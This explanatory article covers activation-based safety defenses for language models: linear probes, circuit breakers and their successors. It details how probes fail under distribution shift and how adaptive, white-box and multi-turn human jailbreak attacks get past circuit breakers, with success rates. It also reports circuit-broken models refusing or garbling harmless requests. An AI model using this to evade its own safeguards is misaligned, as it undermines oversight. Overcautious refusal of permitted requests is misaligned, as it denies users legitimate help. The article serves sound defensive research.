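# Internal-activation safety defenses under distribution shift in inputs

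## What the defenses do and what it means for inputs to shift

Internal-activation safety defenses aim to keep a large language model from giving harmful help, such as instructions for a cyberattack, by working on the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. Most other defenses work on the text itself. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and many also run a second model that reads the conversation and blocks what looks dangerous. Both can fail when a user rewords a request cleverly enough. Researchers call a prompt that gets around a model's safety training a jailbreak. The internal numbers seemed more reliable than the text, and researchers have built two kinds of defense on them. One reads the numbers and raises an alarm when it detects signs of harm. The other retrains the model so that the numbers behind a harmful answer no longer form properly.

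Every such defense is built from a finite set of examples and then applied to inputs outside that set. Whether it still works on those inputs has to be tested, and the published results are mixed.

### From tokens to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. Nearly all current models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer's computation as a running sum. The model looks up each token's vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, in a table. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block gathers information from the current and earlier positions in the text, so the vector for "shoot" differs between a question about photography and one about a murder. A feed-forward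 block then transforms each vector on its own. Each block adds its result to the vector it received. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

For each prompt, the model produces one vector per token position at each layer, so a model with 32 layers produces 3,200 vectors for a 100-token prompt. These vectors are called hidden activations or internal representations.

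One reason activations may show harm more reliably than words do is that requests have far more possible wordings than meanings. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that a network's layers gradually compress the enormous space of inputs into more abstract and structured concepts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes a feature as a direction in the space of activations, and that a vector lying far along the direction has a lot of the feature. If harmfulness has such a direction, a very simple instrument should be able to measure it, whatever the wording.

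*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) provides some direct evidence for this. It reports separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in a model's activations. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal, so the model complied, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong. A detector that used the harmfulness signal caught 75% of persuasion-style jailbreaks on the model Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a dedicated text classifier, caught 17.8%. Researchers who study deception similarly hope that when a model produces misleading text, traces of what lies behind it may remain in the activations. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes this as the key promise of the approach.

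How much activations add to the text is less clear than this suggests. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors trained on the computations that produced a behavior with monitors trained on the same model's computations over an altered transcript, such as a paraphrase. Monitors trained on the original computations consistently did better, but by at most 0.014 over the strongest alternative, on an accuracy scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The advantage was larger where paraphrasing changed what the model did. Running the same model over a similar text therefore recovered most of the useful signal in these tests.

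### Reading activations and changing how they form

*Representation Engineering* (2023) divides work on activations into reading and control, and the defenses split along the same line.

Probes are small classifiers trained on a model's hidden activations to detect a property such as harmfulness. They read the activations without changing the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) points out that they also add very little computation, since the model has to compute the activations anyway.

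Other defenses change the model itself. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, retrain a model so that its internal states break down when it starts to produce harmful text. Their method, representation rerouting (RR), pushes activations on harmful text to be orthogonal to their original values, and uses a retain set of harmless examples to keep the other activations close to what they were. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the hidden activations and trains the model to behave well anyway. Casper and colleagues use these perturbations to represent failures that nobody has yet found an input for, and do not expect real attackers to alter the activations directly.

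The linear probe is the easiest of these to follow in full. It multiplies each number in an activation vector x by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

score = w·x + b

The operator picks a threshold and flags every text that scores above it. Developers fit w and b to activations from labeled texts, usually with logistic regression. A text has one vector per token, so a probe also needs an aggregation rule, such as averaging, to turn many values into one score.

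Suppose activations had only two numbers. The first rises with dangerous content, and the second rises when a text reads like step-by-step instructions. Most harmful texts in the training set were instructions, so fitting gave weight to both numbers, with w = (2, 1) and b = −4. The threshold is 0. A request for working malware with activation (3, 1) scores 2·3 + 1·1 − 4 = 3, so the probe flags it. A question about baking with activation (1, 1) scores 2·1 + 1·1 − 4 = −1, so it passes.

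Moving an activation at right angles to w does not change the probe's score, so the point (4, −1) also scores 3. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses the same formula in up to 5,120 dimensions. With 5,120 dimensions, an activation can move in 5,119 independent directions without changing the score.

### Ordinary shift and targeted inputs

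Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs developers used to train a defense or choose its threshold and the inputs it receives later.

Much of this shift is ordinary, meaning that no one is targeting the defense. Users bring new topics and phrasings, paste in whole codebases, or spread a request over several turns of conversation. Kramár and colleagues deliberately included some ordinary shift in their evaluation. They left long prompts out of the probes' training data, because training on them takes a lot of compute, and then tested the probes on harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

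A targeted input is one that somebody chose or optimized to get past a particular defense. Under ordinary shift, an error rate measured on a fair sample of the new inputs is a reasonable guide to the next sample. Someone who searches for failures does not draw a fair sample, so the average error rate is a poor guide to what they will find. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a probe that blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an attack adapted to the defenses.

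Published jailbreaks fall between the two, because whether an input counts as targeted depends on which defense it is used against. The people who wrote these prompts wanted to defeat a model's refusal training. For a probe built afterwards, the prompts are closer to an unfamiliar style of writing than to a targeted attack, even though the user sending them means harm. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors against twelve families of published jailbreaks and assumed an attacker who reuses known prompts without access to the detector.

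### Counting the errors

Retrained models are usually evaluated by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful behavior. An automated judge often decides which answers count as harmful, and it makes mistakes. Tehabsim and colleagues reviewed 40 answers that the judge from HarmBench, a common benchmark, had marked as harmful, and found that only 3 met a stricter test of actionable harm.

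A detector's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful inputs that it misses. Recall, or the true positive rate, is one minus the FNR. The FNR differs from the attack success rate (ASR) because the model may refuse a request that the detector missed.

Unlike both rates, AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every harmful example scores above every harmless one.

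The table below gives invented counts for one probe and one fixed threshold, on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. In the second and third columns of figures, a shift has moved every score by the same amount.

| | Familiar inputs | Every score one unit higher | Every score one unit lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts flagged, of 100 | 90 | 99 | 61 |
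| Harmless texts flagged, of 1,000 | 50 | 260 | 4 |
| FNR | 10% | 1% | 39% |
| FPR | 5% | 26% | 0.4% |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The AUROC doesn't change, because adding the same number to every score leaves their order unchanged. Yet the probe in the middle blocks a quarter of harmless requests, and the one on the right lets through almost four times as many harmful requests as before. How bad this is depends on the traffic. If a service receives a million harmless requests a day, an FPR of 5% already means 50,000 false alarms, and an FPR of 26% would make the probe unusable as a blocker. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues weight false alarms on everyday requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

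### When the ranking survives and the threshold does not

The same thing can happen to the two-number probe. If longer prompts move every activation by (1, 1), every score rises by 3. The malware request goes from 3 to 6 and the baking question from −1 to 2, which is above the threshold. This is a threshold failure, because the malware request still scores higher and a new threshold anywhere between 2 and 6 would repair the probe.

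This happens with real probes too. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a false-positive rate of 5% on 200 curated, harmless prompts. On harmless prompts from real users, the linear probe's rate was between 12% and 26%, depending on the model and the dataset. Recalibrating on real traffic brought the rate back to about 5% or below, but average detection across the twelve jailbreak families fell from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. A new threshold restores the target false-positive rate but not the performance measured on curated prompts, and some of that performance was never achievable on real traffic.

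A detector can also have a high AUROC but catch very few attacks at the chosen threshold. In the same study, MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts, had an AUROC of 0.942 on one jailbreak family on Llama-2. It caught 11% of those prompts at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The attack prompts' scores were in a narrow band just below the stricter threshold, which barely affects AUROC because it averages over all thresholds. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a less extreme case, in which a monitor for AI agents that included activations among its inputs had an AUROC of 0.957 but a recall of only 64% at a threshold set for a 5% FPR.

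In a ranking failure, a harmless input scores higher than a harmful one, so no threshold can separate them. For example, a harmless recipe written as strict instructions might have the activation (0.5, 4) and score 1, while a harmful request written as a story has the activation (2, −0.5) and scores −0.5. Any threshold low enough to catch the story also flags the recipe. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports a similar failure in five probes. Their AUROCs were 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test but only 0.701 to 0.860 on matched pairs of prompts, and choosing new thresholds on matched examples still left substantial error.

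Many cases involve both failures. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one dataset, but they caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another. The scores had fallen, and AUROC had also dropped from around 0.9 to between 0.67 and 0.84.

### Harm, or something that came with it

The probe misclassified the recipe because it relied partly on instructional phrasing, which accompanied harmful content in its training data but is not itself harmful. The training examples could not have exposed this mistake, since relying on that phrasing improved the probe's score on inputs like them.

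The central question about all of these defenses is whether they track harm itself or something that accompanied harm in their training data. The probes that Tsatsos trained seem to track some of each. At their default threshold they flagged 59% to 81% of toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, which looks like harm detection, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that merely sound alarming. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested the question more directly on detectors meant to check a text against a written rule. When they deleted the rule or swapped it for another, detection accuracy stayed the same. Those detectors, including an activation probe, were responding to the scenario and hardly at all to the rule.

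Shifts in inputs could also affect defenses that retrain the model. Zou and colleagues argue that circuit breakers should work against any attack, because the representation a model uses to produce a harmful output does not depend on what elicited it. If that is right, a modest set of harmful texts is enough to find the representation and disrupt it. But if the activations on those texts also reflect another shared feature, such as a topic, a format, or being the first reply in a conversation, training may make the disruption depend on that feature instead. The model could then still produce harmful answers that lack the feature.

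## Circuit breakers against attacks absent from their training

Before circuit breakers, a common way to harden a model was adversarial training, in which developers run a known attack, collect the prompts that work and train the model to refuse them. This tends to fix the known attack and leave others open. In 2024, Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers, which are trained on harmful answers instead of attack prompts, and their models resisted a range of attacks very well. Later tests by other researchers found much higher success rates for attackers who could adapt to the model, and also found that circuit-broken models refuse or garble many harmless requests.

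### How representation rerouting works

RR needs two sets of text. The harmful set pairs short harmful requests with harmful answers. Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write these across a wide range of categories, and dropped any whose wording overlapped heavily with the test requests in HarmBench. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests from the XSTest collection that sound dangerous.

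Llama-3-8B, one of the two models Zou and colleagues retrained, already refused most harmful requests. A harmful request can put such a model into a refusing state, so the harmful state that training should target never appears. They therefore added harmful answers without the preceding requests to the training data, which cut the average ASR over six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also included refusals in the retain set. Leaving these out lowered the ASR further, to 0.6%, but harmed the model's general abilities.

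Training uses a frozen copy of the model as a reference and a second copy with small trainable matrices, known as LoRA adapters, added to it. The adapters change the second copy's behavior while its original weights stay fixed. At each step, both copies process the same texts, and the training program compares their activations at layers 10 and 20.

On harmful text, the rerouting loss is

L_harm = max(0, cos(h, h′))

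where h is the frozen copy's activation and h′ is the trained copy's. The cosine is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Replacing negative values with zero is an operation called ReLU.

Suppose again that activations have only two numbers, and that the frozen copy's activation on a harmful text is (3, 4).

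- If the trained copy's activation is (6, 8), the vectors are parallel. The cosine is 1 and so is the loss, even though the vector has doubled in length.
- At (5, 0), the dot product is 15 and both lengths are 5, so the loss is 15/25 = 0.6.
- At (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0. The vectors are orthogonal and the loss is 0.
- At (−3, −4), the cosine is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Training gains nothing by pushing past a right angle.

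On the retain set, the loss is the straight-line (L2) distance between the two copies' activations:

L_retain = ‖r − r′‖

If a harmless activation has drifted from (1, 2) to (1, 2.4), this loss is 0.4.

The total is a weighted sum of the two losses, with weights that change over the T training steps:

c_harm = α(1 − t/2T)  and  c_retain = α · t/2T

Zou and colleagues used 150 steps and set α to 10 for Llama-3-8B. The weights on the harmful and harmless losses start at about 10 and 0. At step 75 they are 10 × (1 − 75/300) = 7.5 and 10 × 75/300 = 2.5, and at step 150 both are 5. Training therefore focuses on disrupting harmful text at first, and the weight on harmless text grows with each step. At step 75, a harmful activation still parallel to its original and the drifted harmless one would give a total loss of 7.5 × 1 + 2.5 × 0.4 = 8.5. Turning the harmful activation to a right angle to its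 original would reduce the total to 1.

The procedure took 20 minutes on one GPU. Zou and colleagues also tried pushing harmful activations toward random directions instead. Some versions failed to train, and one that did had an average attack success rate of 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss.

The rerouting loss pushes harmful activations away from their original direction, and any direction at right angles to the original satisfies it. The loss doesn't train the model to refuse, so a circuit-broken model often starts an answer and then drifts into nonsense.

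### The case for covering outputs

Zou and colleagues expect a harmful answer to depend on the same activations whatever prompt led to it, so they think a defender only has to cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs. They add that a model writes an answer in many steps, each of which gives the defense another chance to interrupt. If refusal training leaves the harmful states intact, it provides no such chance once an attack gets past the initial refusal.

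Even if that expectation is right, the harmful set must also contain answers similar enough to the ones attackers want. Testing the argument therefore requires new kinds of harm as well as new attacks.

A comparison on Mistral-7B supports the idea that training that covers harmful outputs protects against new attacks better than training that covers specific attacks. One version of the model was adversarially trained to resist an attack that optimizes a prompt using the model's weights. That attack succeeded 7.8% of the time against this version and 11.2% of the time against the circuit-broken version. But two attacks that use another language model to write persuasive prompts succeeded 69% and 60% of the time against the adversarially trained version, and 18% and 23% of the time against the circuit-broken version. Adversarial training also reduced the model's general ability more, lowering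 its score on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions, from 7.6 to 6.0, while the circuit-broken version scored 7.5.

Zou and colleagues tested ten settings in all. The table shows eight of them, with the ASR before and after RR.

| Kind of input | Access it needs | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Chat | 12.4% → 1.2% | 57.8% → 4.9% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | Chat | 8.3% → 0% | 77.4% → 6.8% |
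| Prompts refined by another model | Chat | 18.7% → 7.5% | 69.5% → 23.3% |
| Requests in six other languages | Chat | 19.3% → 3.5% | 34.1% → 7.3% |
| Prompts optimized on the model | Weights | 44.5% → 2.5% | 88.7% → 11.2% |
| Opening words of the answer supplied | Control of the answer's start | 84.9% → 3.3% | 95.0% → 4.9% |
| Altered input vectors | Weights | 80.4% → 9.6% | 92.1% → 15.7% |
| Altered hidden activations | Weights | 91.2% → 8.7% | 73.7% → 6.2% |
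| Average of all ten settings | | 38.1% → 3.8% | 76.7% → 9.8% |

The attacks were absent from the training data, but the defense had some indirect exposure to attacks of this sort because Zou and colleagues chose settings such as α by checking candidate models against stored attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set. The filter on the harmful set removed requests with similar wording, but the remaining requests could still cover similar topics. The experiment is therefore a good test of new attacks on familiar kinds of harm, but it is weak evidence about new kinds of harm.

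For the image and agent experiments, Zou and colleagues added harmful examples of the relevant kind, either images or agent actions, to the training data. On a model that reads both images and text, an attack that alters the image succeeded 91% of the time before RR and 14% after. Across 100 harmful requests to an AI agent, forcing the agent to begin with a particular action produced the harmful behavior 82% of the time before RR and 14% after. These results show that developers can extend circuit breakers to new settings, but not that circuit breakers trained on text alone would work in them.

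They limited their claims to single-turn conversations. That limit matters because *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a multi-turn jailbreak as highly effective against circuit breakers.

### Kinds of harm the training left out

In a separate test, Zou and colleagues measured how well circuit breakers protect against kinds of harm absent from training. They divided the harmful set into six categories, trained one model on each and attacked every model with requests from all six. Each model resisted attacks well in its own category, but its protection in the others depended largely on how close they were to its training data. Training on broad categories such as harmful and illegal activities gave better protection in other categories than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. The differences were milder on Mistral-7B,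 where Zou and colleagues describe the harmful set as relatively robust to changes of category.

These results fit better with several overlapping internal states that partly reflect the topic than with one state shared by all harmful answers, which is the strongest reading of the argument. With one shared state, a model trained on cybercrime alone would have learned to disrupt it for every kind of harm. Because a new category of misuse is a distribution shift for circuit breakers, developers need a harmful training set that covers the kinds of harm that matter, even if it doesn't need to cover the attacks.

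Changes of format are another kind of shift. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such changes inside the model. They took 159 harmful requests with their answers and made altered copies, some with random capital letters and some translated into five languages. They measured how far retraining had moved the activations for each text, divided the movement on each altered copy by the movement on the original, and kept the lowest ratio for each request. A ratio of 1 would mean that the defense disrupts the altered text as strongly as the original, and 0 would mean that it does not disrupt the altered text at all.

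The public circuit-broken Llama-3-8B averaged 0.63 with movement measured as straight-line distance and 0.49 with it measured as a change of direction. So in the worst case for each request, the defense acted with roughly half to two thirds of its usual strength. That leaves less margin but may still be enough to spoil an answer, and the low attack success rate on translated requests in the original tests suggests that it often is.

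### What happens inside the model during an attack

To check whether RR had the effect its loss was designed to produce, Zou and colleagues gave the original and circuit-broken models the same harmful text and compared their activations token by token. The text was the beginning of a harmful answer, which they supplied so that neither model could begin with a refusal.

At layer 5, before the first layer that the loss acts on, the two models' activations stayed close together. From layer 10 on, the cosine between them changed sharply while the models were still processing the supplied words, so the circuit breaker had activated before the model generated any text of its own. The activations' norms also often became much larger, although the loss does not depend on them.

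In one prompt variation tested on Mistral-7B, the key harmful word had an unusual spelling, and the disruption came later, after the model had begun to write. Zou and colleagues say that models under attack commonly start on the harmful answer, then switch to meaningless text before producing anything useful. The example is only one prompt, but it shows that a change in surface form can delay the disruption without preventing it. This also complicates measuring the ASR, because an automated judge has to classify an answer that opens helpfully and then becomes meaningless.

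A tripped circuit breaker leaves such a clear trace that a probe could detect it, stop the model and show the user a proper refusal. Zou and colleagues also tested whether a probe alone would be enough. They trained probes on the same harmful and retain sets, ran them on every token of an answer and replaced the whole answer with a refusal if any token scored above a threshold. They set the threshold so that this method refused about as many ordinary requests as the circuit-broken models did.

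| Average ASR over five settings | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.6% | 80.6% |
| Linear probe | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| Small neural-network probe | 6.8% | 14.3% |
| RR | 3.1% | 11.2% |

RR came out ahead on average, though not everywhere. On Mistral-7B the neural-network probe did slightly better against handwritten jailbreaks and altered input vectors.

The probes also faced an easier test. Their attackers did not know about the probes and did not try to evade them, whereas some of the attacks on the circuit-broken models were optimized on those models. The probe figures are therefore evidence only about unfamiliar attacks, and Zou and colleagues say that attackers can generally thwart probes easily.

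### Retests with stronger attackers

In July 2024, soon after the original results, a stronger white-box test, with full access to the model's weights, raised the success rate of attacks that alter input vectors from 9.6% to 100%. The original figure was low because the first test was weak.

Simko and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2025 on the public circuit-broken Llama-3-8B. They used six versions of the attack on each of 41 harmful requests and counted only the most harmful answer to each request. HarmBench's judge classified 90% of the requests as successful attacks, compared with 100% on the original model. With StrongREJECT, a judge that grades how harmful an answer is, the rate was 29%, compared with 90% on the original model. By this stricter measure, circuit breakers still prevented about two thirds of the successful attacks, even when the attacker had the model's weights.

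The gap between the judges comes partly from how circuit breakers fail. Simko and colleagues found that HarmBench's judge tends to classify an answer by its first words and can mark it as harmful even if the rest is incoherent. Zou and colleagues used the same judge but checked its decisions by hand.

The number of attempts also mattered. According to HarmBench's judge, individual versions of the attack succeeded between 27% and 54% of the time, but an attacker who tried six versions and needed only one to work succeeded 90% of the time.

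Altering input vectors requires access to the model's weights, so users of a hosted chatbot can't do it. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker that works with text and learns from repeated attempts against the target. They retrained Llama-3-8B and the newer Qwen-3 8B with circuit breakers, using the original set of about 5,000 harmful examples. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) according to five judges. The last judge, which they instructed to count only concrete, usable help, comes closest to measuring real danger.

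| Judge | Llama-3-8B, undefended | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | Qwen-3 8B, undefended | Qwen-3 8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 98.5% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 97.1% |
| JailJudge | 90.8% | 40.7% | 81.4% | 84.5% |
| HarmBench | 83.9% | 38.1% | 72.2% | 65.4% |
| StrongREJECT | 76.8% | 24.7% | 64.3% | 49.2% |
| Usable help only | 66.3% | 12.7% | 60.0% | 44.4% |
| Average without StrongREJECT | 84.9% | 47.4% | 77.3% | 72.8% |

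When attacks are judged by whether they produce usable help, circuit breakers cut the attacker's success on Llama-3-8B by about four fifths, a large benefit against an attacker that adapts to its target. On Qwen-3 8B they cut it by only about a quarter. With WildGuard as the only judge, they appear to have no effect. The 2024 average of 3.8% is out of date as an estimate of what a determined attacker can achieve, and no single number can replace it because the result depends so much on the model and the judge.

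Other evidence also suggests that circuit breakers don't work equally well on every model. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied them to two small models that had learned to reason step by step from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The ASR on HarmBench requests fell only from 55% to 53% on one and from 60% to 58% on the other. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may organize their activations differently, but they did not test this explanation. The paper treats the result briefly, but it matters because today's leading models all reason at length. The favorable figures for circuit breakers also come from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

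Circuit breakers do much better when attackers prepare prompts on other models and can't adapt them to the defended one. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) retrained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers and tried 1,900 jailbreak prompts that they had optimized on 19 other models. Retraining cut the share that worked on Mistral-7B from about a third to 1%. On Llama-3-8B none worked after retraining, but this means little because only about 1% had worked before. Most would-be misusers can get hold of prompts prepared on other models, and circuit breakers worked well against them on Mistral-7B, as originally argued. But the retrained models had a serious problem with harmless requests.

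### The cost on harmless requests

Zou and colleagues measured how often models refused 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Adding circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3-8B and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral-7B. Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model at the time, refused 20.6%.

Outside testers soon found a much larger effect on refusals with OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound as if they could be harmful. The public circuit-broken Llama-3-8B refused 38.5% of these, compared with 4% for the original model and 9% for Claude 3 Opus. Claude's lower rate makes it hard to attribute the circuit-broken model's refusals to general caution. On WildChat, the same testers got figures close to the published ones, so the disagreement came from the choice of requests. Many of the WildChat refusals concerned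 things unrelated to danger, such as copyrighted characters.

The circuit-broken model refused to help a person who had Covid and could barely breathe, because the request ended by asking for treatment "without breaking the law". The original model answered prompts of this kind. RR seems to have made the model react to words that often accompany harm, even in harmless requests, although the retain set included harmless requests that sound dangerous. That can't be the full explanation, since the model also refused harmful requests in French and a veiled threat that contained no alarming words. It had apparently learned something about harm as well as something about the vocabulary that goes with it.

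An experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests that over-refusal depends heavily on the training data. When they retrained Qwen2.5-7B with the original harmful set, refusals on OR-Bench rose only from 1.7% to 6.7%. When they added harmful examples from multi-turn conversations, refusals rose to 34%. The added examples also made the model much safer in long conversations, so developers face a trade-off. Their circuit-broken Llama-3-8B, also trained with these examples, refused 36%, up from 8%.

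Circuit breakers can garble a model's answers to harmless requests without the damage showing up in refusal counts or standard benchmarks. Wertheizer and colleagues tested two circuit-broken models on 1,320 of OR-Bench's hardest harmless requests. Llama-3-8B produced garbled text 77.1% of the time, typically repeating the same fragment, and Mistral-7B did so 22.1% of the time. Neither model garbled any answers without the defense. Llama-3-8B's refusal rate fell from 66% to 17% with the defense, which on its own would suggest that the model had become more helpful. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by only 1.6 points.

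These figures describe models that Wertheizer and colleagues trained themselves, on different data and with the loss at layers 18 to 30 instead of 10 and 20. The public models may garble their output less. Still, one would expect some garbling when a harmless request is treated as harmful, because the loss disrupts activations without training them toward a specific alternative.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks and defenses, criticize evaluations for typically reducing performance to the attack success rate (ASR) alone. Circuit breakers show why this is a mistake, since a model that answers every sensitive request with gibberish has an ASR of zero. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), which proposes a competing defense, describes circuit breakers as surprisingly strong against various attacks but prone to over-refusal.

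### Successors to representation rerouting

Most methods that build on RR try to add what its loss leaves out. Simko and colleagues point out that RR neither pushes harmful activations away from harmless ones nor gathers the harmful ones in a common place, where the model could respond to all of them the same way, for example with a refusal.

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, address the second gap. Their method, RepBend, minimizes a loss with four terms:

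L = ½‖v_safe‖ − α‖v_unsafe‖ − β · sim + γ · KL

Here v_safe and v_unsafe are the changes retraining makes to the activations on safe and unsafe text. The first term keeps the changes on safe text small, and the second rewards large changes on unsafe text. The third rewards similarity (sim) among the activations on unsafe prompts, so that the model produces a consistent refusal instead of random text. The last term, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, keeps the model's predictions on safe text close to the original ones.

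RepBend's second term increases a distance that can grow without limit, whereas RR stops pushing when the vectors reach a right angle. Simko and colleagues note that RepBend's loss can therefore fall toward negative infinity unless training stops in time. In their 2025 retest, the public RepBend version of Llama-3-8B solved 49% of a set of school mathematics problems, down from 75%, while the circuit-broken version kept its original score. RepBend was not clearly better than RR against altered input vectors. Its ASR was 73% under HarmBench's judge, below RR's 90%, but 39% under StrongREJECT, above RR's 29%.

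Simko and colleagues' own method works with relative distances and fills both gaps. For a harmful text, its loss is

L = max(0, d(h′, p) − d(h′, h) + m)

where h is the original activation, h′ is the new one, p is the average of the new harmful activations and d is a measure of distance. The loss reaches zero once h′ is closer to p than to h by a margin m. Suppose m is 1. If h′ is at a distance of 2 from p and 2 from h, the loss is 1. If training moves it to a distance of 1 from p and 3 from h, the loss is max(0, 1 − 3 + 1) = 0, and the pushing stops. A matching loss keeps harmless activations near their old positions and away from p.

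On altered input vectors, this lowered the ASR to 12%, as scored by StrongREJECT. Adding harmful activations that an attack had produced inside the model, an idea from latent adversarial training, lowered it to 5%. The method also carried over better to new formats, with ratios of 0.80 for random capitals and 0.70 for translation, compared with 0.63 and 0.49 for circuit breakers. Under HarmBench's more lenient judge, 76% of the attacks still succeeded.

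Lu and colleagues focus on the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. In plots of circuit-broken models' activations, harmless requests about sensitive subjects were mixed in with harmful ones. Their method, X-Boundary, keeps RR's two losses and adds a third, which pushes the activations behind refusals to be orthogonal to those on sensitive but harmless text. On Llama-3-8B, X-Boundary refused 8% of OR-Bench requests, the same as the original model, and had about the same ASR as circuit breakers.

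Part of this improvement came from training on requests similar to those in the test. Lu and colleagues took their 500 sensitive but harmless requests from OR-Bench's own larger collection, after removing any overlap with the test. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding these requests to the retain set cut refusals on OR-Bench from 34% to 6% even without the new loss. On two hand-written collections, refusals barely changed, going from 20% to 18% on one and from 26% to 28% on the other. Adding the new loss reduced them to 10% and 17%. Distribution shift affects the retain set as well as the harmful set, so a developer who tests only on requests like those in training will underestimate how often real users run into refusals.

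Simko and colleagues (2026) accept that some attacks will get through and try to make the resulting answers useless. They trained models to prefer "honeypot" answers, which sound harmful but contain no workable instructions, over truly harmful ones. With this addition, the average ASR of the circuit-broken Qwen-3 8B fell from 72.8% to 55.1%. Human reviewers rated the usability of its harmful answers 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 4, down from 1.95. On Llama-3-8B, however, the average ASR rose from 47.4% to 54.6%. Simko and colleagues had chosen the strength of the honeypot training by testing against altered input vectors, and the setting that worked best in those tests worked poorly against the adaptive text attacker.

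## Circuit breakers in conversations of several turns

Circuit breakers protect much less well in conversations than against single prompts. RR trains the model on single exchanges, each with one short request and one harmful answer. Chatbot users often write several messages, and a harmful request can emerge gradually without any one message looking dangerous. According to the original argument for circuit breakers, this should make no difference, because the harmful answer depends on the same internal states whatever led up to it. The activations partly explain why protection is weaker in conversations.

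### Human red-teamers

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to get harmful answers out of four defended versions of Llama-3-8B. The first used RR, and the second used latent adversarial training (LAT). The third, DeRTa, was trained to refuse even partway through an answer. The fourth, Cygnet, is a closed model from Gray Swan that also uses circuit breakers.

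The red-teamers could only chat with the model and had no access to its weights or probabilities. They worked through 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Each person had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three people could try the same one independently. An attempt counted as a success only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o judged the answer harmful. Li and colleagues also ran six automated single-turn attacks on the three open models. The figures for automated attacks on Cygnet come from its developers.

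| Defense | Best single automated attack | Any of the automated attacks | Human red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

The paper's main result, an ASR above 70% against defenses with single-digit rates in automated tests, is for LAT and Cygnet. RR did better, but the red-teamers still succeeded on about half of the requests. They found Cygnet easier to break than RR, although Cygnet had done better against automated attacks. Automated single-turn tests are evidently poor predictors of which defense will best resist human attackers.

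Cygnet shows the mechanism most clearly because its chat interface ends the conversation when the circuit breaker trips. The 70.4% counts only harmful answers given before that point, so in 169 of 240 cases the model gave the harmful answer without tripping the breaker. Including answers obtained afterwards through the API, where the conversation could continue, raises the figure to 77.5%.

The comparison with automated attacks has weaknesses, which Li and colleagues acknowledge. People differ from automated attacks in more than the number of turns, since they can change their approach when something fails. About 92% of the successful attempts on HarmBench requests took more than one turn, which suggests that the extra turns mattered, but no group of red-teamers was limited to a single message. No one attacked an undefended Llama-3-8B under the same conditions either, so the results don't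 show how much protection RR still provided. However, the count of successes was strict, since GPT-4o rejected about one in nine of the successes against RR that human reviewers had approved.

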